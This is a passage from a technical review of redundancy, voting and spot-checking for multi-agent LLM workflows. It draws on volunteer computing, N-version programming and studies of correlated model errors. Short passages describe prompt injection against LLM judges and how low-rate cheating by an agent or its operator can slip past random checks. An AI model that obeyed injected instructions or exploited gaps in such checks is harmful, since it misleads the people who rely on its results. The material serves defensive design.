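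On average, 0.22% of a machine's files were wrong, and the worst machine's error rate was 9.8%. About 35% of the machines produced at least one bad file, but the worst tenth of these produced 70% of the errors. Excluding that tenth would have lost the project less than 5% of its valid work, while excluding every machine that ever erred would have lost about 40%. The true error rates may be higher, since the check did not catch wrong values that fell within the possible range.

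At an error rate of 0.2%, a system that runs two copies of a task, and a third if they disagree, would accept a wrong result about 1.2 times in 100,000. This assumes that errors are independent and that wrong answers match. Kondo and colleagues give 0.4 in 100,000, which seems to count only cases where the first two copies are both wrong. Both figures are far below the 2.8% that the same vote gives for agents that misread one invoice in ten.

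The study also found no sign that machines erred together. In 98.6% of pairs, the plotted data show fewer joint errors than independence would predict. This is limited evidence of independence, because most pairs would have recorded no joint error even if their errors had been mildly correlated. Two independent machines with error rates of 0.2% would both err in the same ten-minute period about four times in a million, and the study covered only about 13,000 periods. Each machine also measured its own processor, so the study could not detect errors caused by a difficult task given to several machines.

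### Fewer copies for machines with a good record

Running every job twice halves a project's capacity. SETI@home and BOINC reduced this loss by checking reliable machines less often, which BOINC calls adaptive replication. The server counts how many consecutive results from a machine have passed comparison. Once the count exceeds a threshold, the server duplicates only some of that machine's jobs, and the share falls towards zero as the count grows. At SETI@home, a machine that returned a mismatched result or an impossible value lost its trusted status until it had returned a number of valid results. Anderson reports that the method reduces the number of runs per job from two to nearly one.

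BOINC tracks reliability separately for each combination of machine and program version, because some computers are reliable on their main processor but unreliable on their graphics card. A workflow could do the same for each combination of model version and kind of task. An agent's accuracy on typed invoices is a poor predictor of its accuracy on handwritten ones, and a provider may change a model without changing its name.

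A good record is useful only if past behaviour predicts future behaviour. Kondo and colleagues found that about half of the machines that erred in one week did not err in the next. Errors were sporadic, and machines often went for long periods without any. If a server duplicates 5% of a trusted machine's jobs and the machine suddenly starts to fail on all of them, the server accepts on average 19 wrong results before the first duplicate reveals the problem.

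#### Spot-checks and credibility

*Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms for Volunteer Computing Systems* (Sarmenta, 2001) proposes a test that uses less computation than replicating every job. The server occasionally sends a worker a job whose answer it already knows. If the worker returns a wrong answer, the server blacklists it and discards its past and future results. This works only if workers can't distinguish the tests from ordinary jobs.

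Suppose a share b of the workers are bad, and each bad worker gives a wrong answer with probability s on every job, tests included. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the next result from a worker is wrong after it has passed k tests:

b·s·(1 − s)^k / (1 − b + b(1 − s)^k).

The numerator is the chance that a worker is bad, passes all k tests and then errs. The denominator is the chance that a worker of either kind passes all k tests. Cheating more often does more damage but makes a saboteur fail a test sooner, so the most damaging choice of s is roughly 1/k. For any s, the result is less than b / ((1 − b)·e·k), where e is about 2.718, so doubling the number of tests halves this limit. Voting reduces errors much faster, since each extra vote cuts the error rate by a roughly constant factor, but it requires every job to run at least twice.

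Sarmenta's credibility scheme combines the two methods. The server estimates the probability that each result is right from the worker's record and any matching results from other workers, and it sends the job to more workers until the estimate passes a chosen threshold. Suppose 20% of workers may be bad and the company accepts a 1% chance of error. A worker that has passed 20 tests has at most a 0.46% chance of being wrong on the next job, so a single result from it is enough. If a tenth of its jobs are tests, it will have passed 20 after about 200 jobs.

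A newcomer has passed no tests, and its result has up to a 20% chance of being wrong. If two newcomers agree, the chance that both are wrong is 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.8²), or 5.9%, assuming they err independently and wrong answers always match. Three matching newcomers reduce that chance to 1.5%, and four to 0.4%. The server therefore needs four matching results from newcomers to reach the confidence it gets from one established worker.

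Spot-checks are good at finding faulty machines only when those machines err often. Kondo and colleagues consider a population in which 35% of machines err on 0.3% of their jobs and a tenth of all jobs are tests. They calculate that each machine would have to process 5,300 jobs before the error rate among accepted results fell to 1 in 100,000. But their formula still gives about 3 in 10,000 after 5,300 jobs, and reaching the target takes about 17,000 jobs, or 46 years at one job a day. Voting on two copies of each job, with a third if they disagree, would meet the target immediately.

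### Finding groups that collude

The credibility calculation treats two matching answers as independent evidence, so a colluding pair can exploit it. But over many jobs, colluders' answers match each other's and differ from everyone else's, and a server that records which machines agreed can look for this pattern. *Defeating Colluding Nodes in Desktop Grid Computing Platforms* develops a heuristic for identifying such groups, which was effective in simulations where most machines were honest.

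Du, Wei and colleagues (2010) designed *RunTest* for cloud services in which data passes through a chain of functions, each offered by several competing providers. *Service Integrity Assurance in Large-Scale Cloud Systems* (Du, 2011) describes the method in detail. A trusted portal sends each item through one chain of providers. After the result comes back, the portal replays a random sample of the items through other providers and compares the outputs of each function. When a provider first handles an item, it can't tell whether the portal will replay it. Providers also sign hashes of their inputs and outputs, so the portal can prove which provider gave which answer.

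The portal links two providers of the same function if they have agreed on every input they shared. Honest providers always agree, so once the portal has compared every pair, the honest providers form a clique, a group in which every member is linked to every other. If more than half of a function's providers are honest, any provider that belongs to no clique containing more than half of the providers must be malicious.

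If two of five providers collude, a random pair contains both colluders one time in ten, and one colluder and one honest provider six times in ten, so the colluders can't avoid being compared with honest providers. If three colluded, they would form the majority clique, and RunTest would flag the two honest providers as malicious.

Du's later system, IntTest, makes this harder by combining disagreements across all functions. Two honest providers never disagree, so at least one member of every disagreeing pair is malicious. The number of malicious providers is therefore at least the size of the smallest set that includes a member of every such pair. IntTest needs an honest majority only across the whole system, and colluders who attack many functions are exposed because they disagree with many honest providers.

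Du tested RunTest on a weather-data application with three functions and five providers for each. The portal replayed 20% of items once, and either 20% or 40% of the providers were malicious. The malicious providers followed five attack patterns, from always cheating independently to colluding only some of the time. RunTest identified all the malicious providers in each pattern, with no more than about 1,500 replayed items. It added an average of 0.2 runs per item, compared with four for a full vote among all five providers, which detected cheating sooner.

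Only 45% to 86% of the results in these tests were correct, depending on the attack pattern, because RunTest releases results while it is still replaying items to find bad providers. Du suggests that an application could treat results as tentative until the replay finishes, and a later version of the system corrects some of the wrong results automatically. A workflow that relied on sampling alone would likewise identify a bad agent after later nodes had already used its output.

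### Checks inside a data-processing graph

Large data-processing jobs are the closest older parallel to agent workflows because they also run as graphs of dependent steps. Many use MapReduce, which splits the input into blocks that workers called mappers process in parallel. Other workers, called reducers, combine the results. Costa, Pasin and colleagues (2011), in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerant MapReduce*, built a version that tolerates arbitrary faults and found that it used about twice the resources.

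*SecureMR*, by Wei, Du and colleagues (2009), duplicates only some tasks and adds a check when a mapper passes its output to a reducer. The mapper sends a trusted master a signed hash of each part of its output. If two mappers did the same task, the master compares their hashes, which takes much less work than comparing the data. A dishonest mapper could still send the master the right hash and the reducer the wrong data, so the reducer hashes what it receives and compares the result with the master's hash. If the two hashes differ, the mapper's signatures prove the fault.

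If the master assigns all copies of a task at the start, colluding mappers can find out which tasks only they hold and cheat on those. SecureMR can instead assign the second copy only after the first mapper has committed to its answer, so the first mapper has to decide whether to cheat without knowing who, if anyone, will repeat the task. An agent workflow could likewise store the first executor's answer before calling the second.

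A SecureMR prototype with 11 workers counted words in a gigabyte of text. Without duplicates, hashing and signing added less than 10 seconds to a job of about 250 seconds. Duplicating 40% of tasks added a further 5% to 12%. The detection rates come from formulas, not from attacks on the prototype. In one example, 50 workers share jobs of 20 tasks each, and the colluding workers cheat half the time. With 40% duplication, the probability of catching a given cheater within 15 jobs is about 91% if about 15% of the workers collude, and 77% if half do.

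#### Where to place the checks

In *Assured Cloud-Based Data Analysis with ClusterBFT* (Stephen and Eugster, 2013), the user sets the number of checks in a graph and the software places them. A check just after the data loads would catch little because few steps have run, while checking only at the end would catch more but the whole job might have to run again. ClusterBFT scores each point by the share of the input that flows through it and its distance from other checks, then picks the highest-scoring points one at a time.

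ClusterBFT copies whole sections of the graph between checks instead of voting on each step. Every copy sends a hash of its data at each chosen point to a trusted verifier, which needs f + 1 matching hashes. If too few match before a deadline, the section runs again with more copies. In a test on 32 untrusted machines, an analysis of Twitter followers ran in four copies. Compared with a single unchecked run, it took at most 9% longer with one check, 14% longer with two and 19% longer with three. The copies ran in parallel, so these increases in elapsed time don't reflect the total amount of computing, which grew about fourfold.

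Another test, using a job that analysed airline traffic, compared two checks inside the graph with a single check at the end. One machine always corrupted its output. The figures in the table are multiples of those for a single run without checks.

| Copies started | Elapsed time, checks inside | Elapsed time, end check only | Processor time, checks inside | Processor time, end check only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
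| 2 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 3, all on time | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 3, one correct copy late | 1.6 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The inner checks saved about a quarter of the elapsed time when the job needed a rerun, but made no difference when enough correct copies arrived on time. Starting with two copies instead of three did not always save processor time. With a machine that always failed, the rerun pushed processor time above that of three copies that arrived on time.

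#### How to trace a bad machine

When a replicated section returns a bad hash, any machine that worked on it could be faulty. ClusterBFT narrows the possibilities by giving machines overlapping sets of jobs. If a section that ran on machines 1 to 5 fails, and then one that ran on machines 4 to 8 fails, and only one machine is faulty, it must be machine 4 or 5. When several machines are faulty, the software first collects groups of possibly faulty machines, with no machine in more than one group. Once there are as many groups as faulty machines, each group must contain exactly one faulty machine, and later failures narrow each group separately.

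Stephen and Eugster tested this in a simulation of 250 machines. When a faulty machine corrupted at least 60% of its jobs, the software needed fewer than 20 completed jobs before each group contained one faulty machine. It took longer when the machine failed less often. Working machines that had shared jobs with a faulty one were also suspected for a time, but by the end of the reported trials only the faulty machines still had a high suspicion score.

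### What carries over to agents

SecureMR and ClusterBFT keep delays low partly by starting later steps before the comparison finishes. A SecureMR reducer doesn't wait for the duplicate of a map task, and ClusterBFT can start the next job while the verifier is still collecting hashes. This is safe when the system can throw away the later work. The company could let its agent start matching payments while a second agent rereads the invoices, but the check has to finish before anything posts to the ledger. Running multiple copies of a section of the graph is also safe only if the section has no outside effects, since three copies of the reconcile agent could post the same debt three times.

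Running copies of a whole section and voting only at the end suits ordinary programs better than agents. Suppose a section has five steps, errors are independent and wrong results match, which is the worst case. If each step is right 99.8% of the time, roughly as in the volunteer measurements, a 2-of-3 vote at the end is right 99.97% of the time. If each step is right 90% of the time, the vote is right only 63% of the time, because a copy often goes wrong in at least one of the five steps. Voting after every step would raise this to 87%.

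All of these systems also rely on honest executors giving the same answer. ClusterBFT's prototype had to restrict programs to whole numbers or cut off the last decimals, and RunTest assumes that two honest providers never differ. If two honest agents agree on 95% of items, they have only a 36% chance of agreeing on 20 items in a row, so honest agents would soon stop forming a clique. A designer could link agents that agree on, say, 90% of items, but a colluder who cheats on one item in twenty might then remain in the clique.

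Blacklisting has a similar problem. An honest agent that errs on 10% of tasks has only a 12% chance of passing 20 spot-checks in a row, so removing executors after one failure would eliminate about 88% of such agents. Operators would have to estimate each agent's error rate instead, which takes many more tests. They can test an invoice-processing node by mixing in invoices that an accountant has already checked, but they have no checked answers for a new summary or plan.

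A more basic difference is where errors come from. An overheated processor corrupts whatever job it is running, so another machine will probably get that job right, and repeated failures indicate which machine is faulty. A smudged invoice can cause every agent that reads it to make errors, and a tracing method may then wrongly attribute those errors to the agents that received the hardest scans. A workflow should therefore record failures by task as well as by executor, so that weak agents can be distinguished from bad documents.

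The incentives differ too. Volunteers who cheated mostly wanted a higher score, and each faked job was worth little, so they had to cheat often and risk repeated checks. An agent's operator who is paid per task and secretly uses a cheaper model is in much the same position, so random checks should work against that operator. But someone who wants to divert one large payment needs to cheat only once. If the system checks a random 5% of a trusted agent's work, that person has a 95% chance of escaping, so the checking rate must depend on the transaction's value as well as the agent's record.

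## Experiments on whether redundant executors fail independently

The volunteer-computing data could not show whether a hard task makes several executors fail at once. Software engineers had tested this in the 1980s while studying N-version programming, in which separate programmers write N versions of a program from one specification, every version runs on each input, and a voter takes the majority output. Writing N programs costs about N times as much as writing one, so interest stayed mostly within safety-critical engineering. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports new experiments with the technique, now that language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

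### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at two universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, all from the same specification, and produced 27 versions. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. They compared every output with that of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

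The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. At these failure rates, if the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. They failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight versions failed. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence. Contact between students can't easily explain the shared failures, because a version from California failed on all 323 inputs on which one version from Virginia failed.

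About half of the faults in the code involved two or more versions. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer after rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Neither mistake came from the specification. In a questionnaire, the students gave very similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest.

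Proponents of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, blamed Knight and Leveson's result on a casual development process, too little testing and a small programming task. They argued that a more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults, and cited a newer UCLA study that found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their versions failed less often than those in UCLA's earlier experiments, and that the newer study had counted faults without testing whether failures coincided. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs, written by a method close to UCLA's, on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

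Voting also reduced failures in both experiments. In the 1986 experiment, a single version failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and a majority vote of three failed on about 40. Voting therefore removed about 94% of failures, but the remaining rate was more than 30 times the roughly one per million expected if versions failed independently. In the NASA experiment, voting cut the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%.

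One criticism matters more for agents than it did for missile-defense software. Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most of the versions failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. Critics objected that a voter releases a wrong result only when wrong outputs match. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no output has also failed, which is reasonable for software that must respond at once. But an agent workflow can tolerate a delay while a person checks three conflicting invoice totals. It is therefore important to know how often executors give the same wrong answer, as well as how often they err together.

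### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programmers who never communicate can still produce programs that fail together. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all potential programmers whose programs would fail on x. A program chosen at random then fails at a rate equal to the average of θ. Two programs chosen separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so across all inputs they fail together at a rate of

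(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Independence would give only the first term. So, averaged over the choice of programs, failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose agents misread 2.5% of clean invoices and 40% of smudged ones, and one invoice in five is smudged. The average error rate is 10%, as in earlier examples. But two agents both err on 3.25% of invoices, instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent. If wrong readings match, a 2-of-3 vote is wrong on 7.2% of invoices instead of 2.8%. Nearly all of the vote's errors are on smudged invoices.

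Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies between inputs, so they tried several invented distributions. In one, where the average program fails on two in 10,000 inputs, it takes 17 versions to bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion. If versions failed independently, five would be enough. When there are inputs on which more than half of programmers would fail, the system's failure rate levels off above zero as versions are added. In one such distribution, the rate is lowest with seven versions and rises after that.

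*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* later extended this model to programmers who use different methods, and found that the difference in methods makes simultaneous failures less likely. If θ₁ and θ₂ describe the difficulty of each input under two methods, the variance in the formula becomes the covariance of θ₁ and θ₂. When the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and joint failures are rarer than if the two failed independently. An agent that reads a smudged scan and a program that reads the customer's payment record might be such a pair.

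### How often language models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On HuggingFace, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the rate was 42%, against 12.7% for random choice. People would probably exceed the random rate too, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but matching errors affect a vote the same way whatever their cause.

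Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often on Helm and 6.6 points more often on HuggingFace, after allowing for other factors. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm. The regression predicts that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average will agree on wrong answers 13.5 points more often than two average models. A designer who picks the most accurate models will therefore tend to get ones that share wrong answers. Models from different companies can also share errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

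A single model that judges answers by comparing them with its own will also approve a wrong answer if it has made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company.

### Nine judges with about two effective votes

Researchers often express correlation as a number of effective votes, meaning the number of independent votes that would be as informative as the panel:

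effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from the variance of the share of votes that are right. If each of N votes is independently right with probability p, this variance is p(1 − p)/N. A correlation of ρ between votes multiplies the variance by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, which is equivalent to dividing N by that factor. The number of effective votes stays below 1/ρ however large the panel is, a limit that *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) also derives.

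*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured ρ for nine models from seven developers. All nine received the same prompt and judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. The reference answer in these three datasets is the majority label from 100 people. In RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two responses to a prompt.

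On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel of nine had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 2.6. Five judges had 1.96 effective votes, so the last four added only 0.22.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Accuracy of nine-judge vote | Best single judge | Best stable reweighting | Prediction if independent |
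|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 72.2% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 89.5% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

Kohli tried giving more weight to accurate judges and, separately, estimating each judge's error pattern without knowing the right answers. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the vote's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A third method, which weights judges by their correlations, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

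On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, the expected rate would have been about 0.02%. As Kurni warned, a rule that escalates only split votes misses these unanimous errors.

Some of these errors are debatable because people disagreed about many of the items. If 51 people choose one label and 49 choose another, a panel that picks the second counts as wrong. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes, so ambiguity explains only a small part of the shortfall.

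### When more members stop helping

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses effective votes to estimate a majority's accuracy. With n effective votes and average accuracy p, the estimate is

Φ((p − ½) / √(p(1 − p)/n)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Kohli's judges were right 67.5% of the time on average on MNLI. The formula gives 71% for 2.18 votes, close to the actual 72.0%, and 87% for nine independent votes. Kohli's independent prediction is higher because it lets wrong votes split between two labels.

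The estimate works less well elsewhere, because effective votes measure how much the tally varies, while the vote's accuracy also depends on which tasks are hard. In the invoice example, ρ is 0.25, so 101 agents have only 3.9 effective votes. But their majority would be wrong on about 0.4% of invoices, a lower error rate than the majority of five fully independent agents would have. Most agents read even a smudged invoice correctly more often than not, so the majority of a large enough panel is usually right.

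When failures are rare, the number of effective votes can understate the risk that a majority will fail. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, the error correlation pooled over all pairs of versions was only about 0.02, so three versions had 2.9 effective votes. Yet their majority failed more than 30 times as often as it would have if the versions had failed independently. A designer should therefore also measure the error rate of the vote itself, on tasks with known answers.

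*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states that as one model is sampled more times, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of tasks on which the model's most common answer is right. More samples therefore can't correct the vote on a task where the model usually gives the same wrong answer.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive a similar limit for panels of different models answering true-or-false questions. They assume that each model errs when a hidden score falls below a threshold, and that part of the score is common to all models, like the difficulty of the question. If ε is each model's error rate and r the correlation between hidden scores, then even the best possible rule for combining unlimited models has an error rate of

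Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √r).

This equals the share of questions that more than half of such models would get wrong. It is 3.5% for models that are 90% accurate with r = 0.5.

Models may all fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 developers on competition mathematics. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model of hidden scores, fitted to the correlation between every pair of models, predicted 2.3%. The 95% interval around the observed rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole panel fails. That rate limits the accuracy of any method that selects one of the panel's answers, whether by vote or by choosing a model for each question. In this test, the limit was 94.8%.

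### What reduces shared errors

Using models from different developers reduces correlation slightly. The table shows the average correlation in each study and how many effective votes a panel of five would have at that correlation.

| Comparison | Error correlation | Effective votes of five |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions: same developer → different developers | 0.528 → 0.459 | 1.61 → 1.76 |
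| Chen, harder questions: same developer → different developers | 0.402 → 0.380 | 1.92 → 1.98 |
| Kohli, MNLI: same developer → different developers | 0.436 → 0.389 | 1.82 → 1.96 |
| Kohli, MNLI: standard prompt → reworded prompt | 0.391 → 0.394 | 1.95 → 1.94 |
| Kohli, MNLI: no randomness → moderate randomness | 0.391 → 0.393 | 1.95 → 1.94 |
| Kohli, MNLI: direct answer → written reasoning first | 0.391 → 0.456 | 1.95 → 1.77 |

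None of these changes adds as much as a fifth of a vote, and asking the judges to reason first made their errors more alike. Each of the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt tests gave all nine judges the same new prompt each time, so they don't show what would happen if each judge had a different one.

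These experiments also gave every model the same evidence, so they can't show how much separate tools or sources would help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* gives some reason to expect a benefit. It tested models without web access or other tools, and two of the ten hardest questions depended on a government resolution that no model received. Another model would not supply the missing text, but a search tool might. Similarly, if the total on an invoice is illegible, a purchase order could help more than a fourth reading of the scan.

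Designers can also choose models by what each one adds to the panel. Turkmen and colleagues prove that, if errors are independent, the best panel consists of the most accurate models. For correlated errors, the researchers add models one at a time, each time choosing the model whose answers provide the most new information about the right answer. On two sets of questions and a set of film reviews, this method consistently beat choosing by accuracy with the same number of model calls.

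Simpler measures of diversity can be misleading. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) audited five of them on groups drawn from 30 models. One measure, the share of questions that at least one member of a pair gets wrong, ranked groups of three almost exactly as their average error rate did (rank correlation 0.99). Choosing the most "diverse" group by this measure therefore mostly means choosing the least accurate models. After adjusting for accuracy, only the rate at which pairs were wrong together was consistently related to the benefit of voting. Groups with more shared errors gained less, although the relationship was much weaker on hard questions.

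### When a vote beats its best member

In the same audit, a majority vote of three models was more accurate than the best of the three in only 10% of the 4,060 possible groups. That comparison favours the single model, because the best one is picked with hindsight. When the best model was picked on half of the questions and compared with the vote on the other half, the vote was more accurate in 19% of groups. The audit left out 144 of its 500 questions because at least one model's answer was unreadable, and these questions were harder than average. When each group was scored on every question its own members had answered readably, the 10% figure fell to 8%.

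In the Colombian test, the vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate. The best model scored 90.5%, but the vote beat 11 of the other 14, the weakest of which scored 57.7%. A company with no checked answers can't know which model is best for its work, so a vote may be safer than picking one at random. Once it has enough checked answers to identify a clearly better model, using that model alone may be cheaper and more accurate than the vote.

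At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions. This is little evidence of what the models knew or how much a better voting rule could recover, because each question had four options and 15 random guessers would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. Similarly, when Chen asked a set of graduate-level science questions without the answer options, no model was right on 12.7% of them, a larger share than in multiple-choice form. Chen also tried four programs that choose a model for each question, and none captured more than a small part of the possible gain.

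Voting works better when wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose an agent reads a blurred amount correctly 40% of the time, and its errors are spread evenly over nine other amounts. Each wrong amount gets under 7% of the votes, so the right one should win if there are enough votes. Counting only the votes for the right amount and any one wrong amount, the formula in *Diversity Combining* gives the right amount 86%. A rule that requires more than half of all votes would usually reject the right amount, so such tasks need a rule that accepts the most common answer. But if most agents misread the blur in the same way, that rule would accept the wrong amount.

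*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found that committees of different models made judging more resistant to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the judge in the text under review. The correlation between the models' errors was low enough for voting to work. An instruction that fools one model doesn't necessarily fool the others, although an attacker who knows which models are on the committee could look for one that does.

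## Experiments on language-model agents that vote or seek consensus

The panels in the previous experiments voted once on each question. In a workflow, agents may vote at every step, and each accepted answer becomes the input to the next step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this repeated voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models had solved the puzzle reliably only with up to five or six disks.

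### A vote on every move

The system, called MAKER, uses separate model calls for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which goes into the next step's prompt. No call includes the task's history, so the prompt stays short however long the task runs.

At each step, MAKER keeps calling the model until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose each call is right with probability p and, as the worst case, all wrong answers match. The right answer then wins the step with probability

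p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k),

and all s steps come out right with probability

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

If each call is right 99.9% of the time, requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle without an error, and requiring a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance. If each call is right only 90% of the time, requiring a lead of eight gives a 97.6% chance.

A step takes about k/(2p − 1) calls on average, which is three at 99.9% accuracy and ten at 90%. The required lead, k, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so total calls grow as s ln s. At 90% accuracy, making the task ten times longer adds about one vote to the lead. Calls for the same step can run in parallel, so elapsed time grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

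This rule uses fewer calls than a fixed-size panel because it adds votes only on disputed steps. The 50-node workflow discussed earlier needed 13 executors per node to be right in 99% of runs. Requiring a lead of four votes reaches the same target with an average of five calls per node. A 13-member panel that stopped as soon as seven answers matched would still need nearly eight on average.

Assigning several steps to each call makes voting more expensive because two long answers rarely match in full. In the paper's model, with 90% accuracy per step and the same required vote lead, the expected cost is about 2.6 times as high with ten steps per call as with one, and about 175 times as high with 50.

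Meyerson and colleagues first measured several models' error rates on a sample of moves, then calculated what the full task would cost with each. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and a lead of three votes. Reasoning models with higher prices per call would have cost more in total even if they had made no errors.

#### Discarding suspect answers

MAKER discards any response that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and calls the model again. The researchers had noticed that confused models tend to write long responses and break the required format. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

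Discarding long responses had little effect on the average error rate because they were rare. Its main benefit was to reduce the number of steps whose first two votes were both wrong. If errors had been independent, this should have happened on at most one or two steps in the whole puzzle. It happened on many more when the software accepted long responses and tried to repair their formatting. A workflow could apply the same rule without knowing the right answer. For example, if an invoice extraction returned a malformed table, the workflow could rerun the extraction instead of patching the table.

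An earlier check for shared errors ran the model twice over the same 10,000 moves and found no move that it got wrong both times. But at an error rate of about one in 1,000, the expected number of such moves is only 0.01 if errors are independent, so a sample of this size would not have revealed even a large excess of shared errors.

#### The result and the step that took 18 votes

MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most steps needed only the minimum three votes, though one took 18 votes, and the number of undecided steps fell exponentially with each further round. The prompt listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, but some responses treated the first disk in a list as the top one and so arrived at the same illegal move.

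In the sample responses, MAKER's voting rule helped by splitting the wrong votes. Two responses gave the same wrong move but different resulting positions, one with the disk at the bottom of the peg and the other with it on top. MAKER compares the move and the position together, so it counted these as different answers. When the researchers drew more samples after the vote had ended, the right answer's lead kept growing.

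#### Why the puzzle suits voting

The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. A short prompt held everything it needed for each move. Each position has only one correct next move under the strategy, so a program could compare answers exactly, and the researchers could measure error rates in advance. Those rates barely changed as the number of disks grew.

Meyerson and colleagues say their method requires that, at each step, the right answer is likely to appear and no wrong answer is more likely. They also acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle, so a workflow with tiered checks would have a program recompute each move instead of holding a vote. Reading an invoice total has one right answer, as the puzzle does, but writing a summary for the finance director does not.

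In a small follow-up test on multiplication problems, which still have exact answers, GPT-4.1 mini agents also voted on how to divide up the task. They split each problem into parts, solved the parts and voted on how to combine them. With enough votes, they solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

### When most calls get a step wrong

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) extends step-by-step voting to another exact procedure. A model computed the hash function MD5 through 196 tool calls, copying four intermediate values from each call to the next. Success required both taking a majority vote on the arithmetic, as MAKER does, and keeping the model's earlier reasoning in its prompt, which MAKER does not do.

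A less regular puzzle shows where voting fails. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of coloured pieces on a single row must swap places by sliding and jumping. With 12 pieces of each colour, it takes only 168 moves. The prompt again contained the optimal strategy, and a separate call made each move. In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, one tested model, o4-mini, erred on no more than 8% of attempts at any step. In Checkers Jumping, it was almost always right on most steps but wrong more than half the time on a few.

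Requiring a larger voting lead makes a step less reliable when the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If a model gets a step right 40% of the time and its wrong answers match, the right answer has a 23% chance of winning when a three-vote lead is required, and a 1.7% chance when a ten-vote lead is required. The table shows how often each method solved the whole puzzle. The votes required a three-vote lead.

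| Model and pieces of each colour | One call per move | Vote on each move | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
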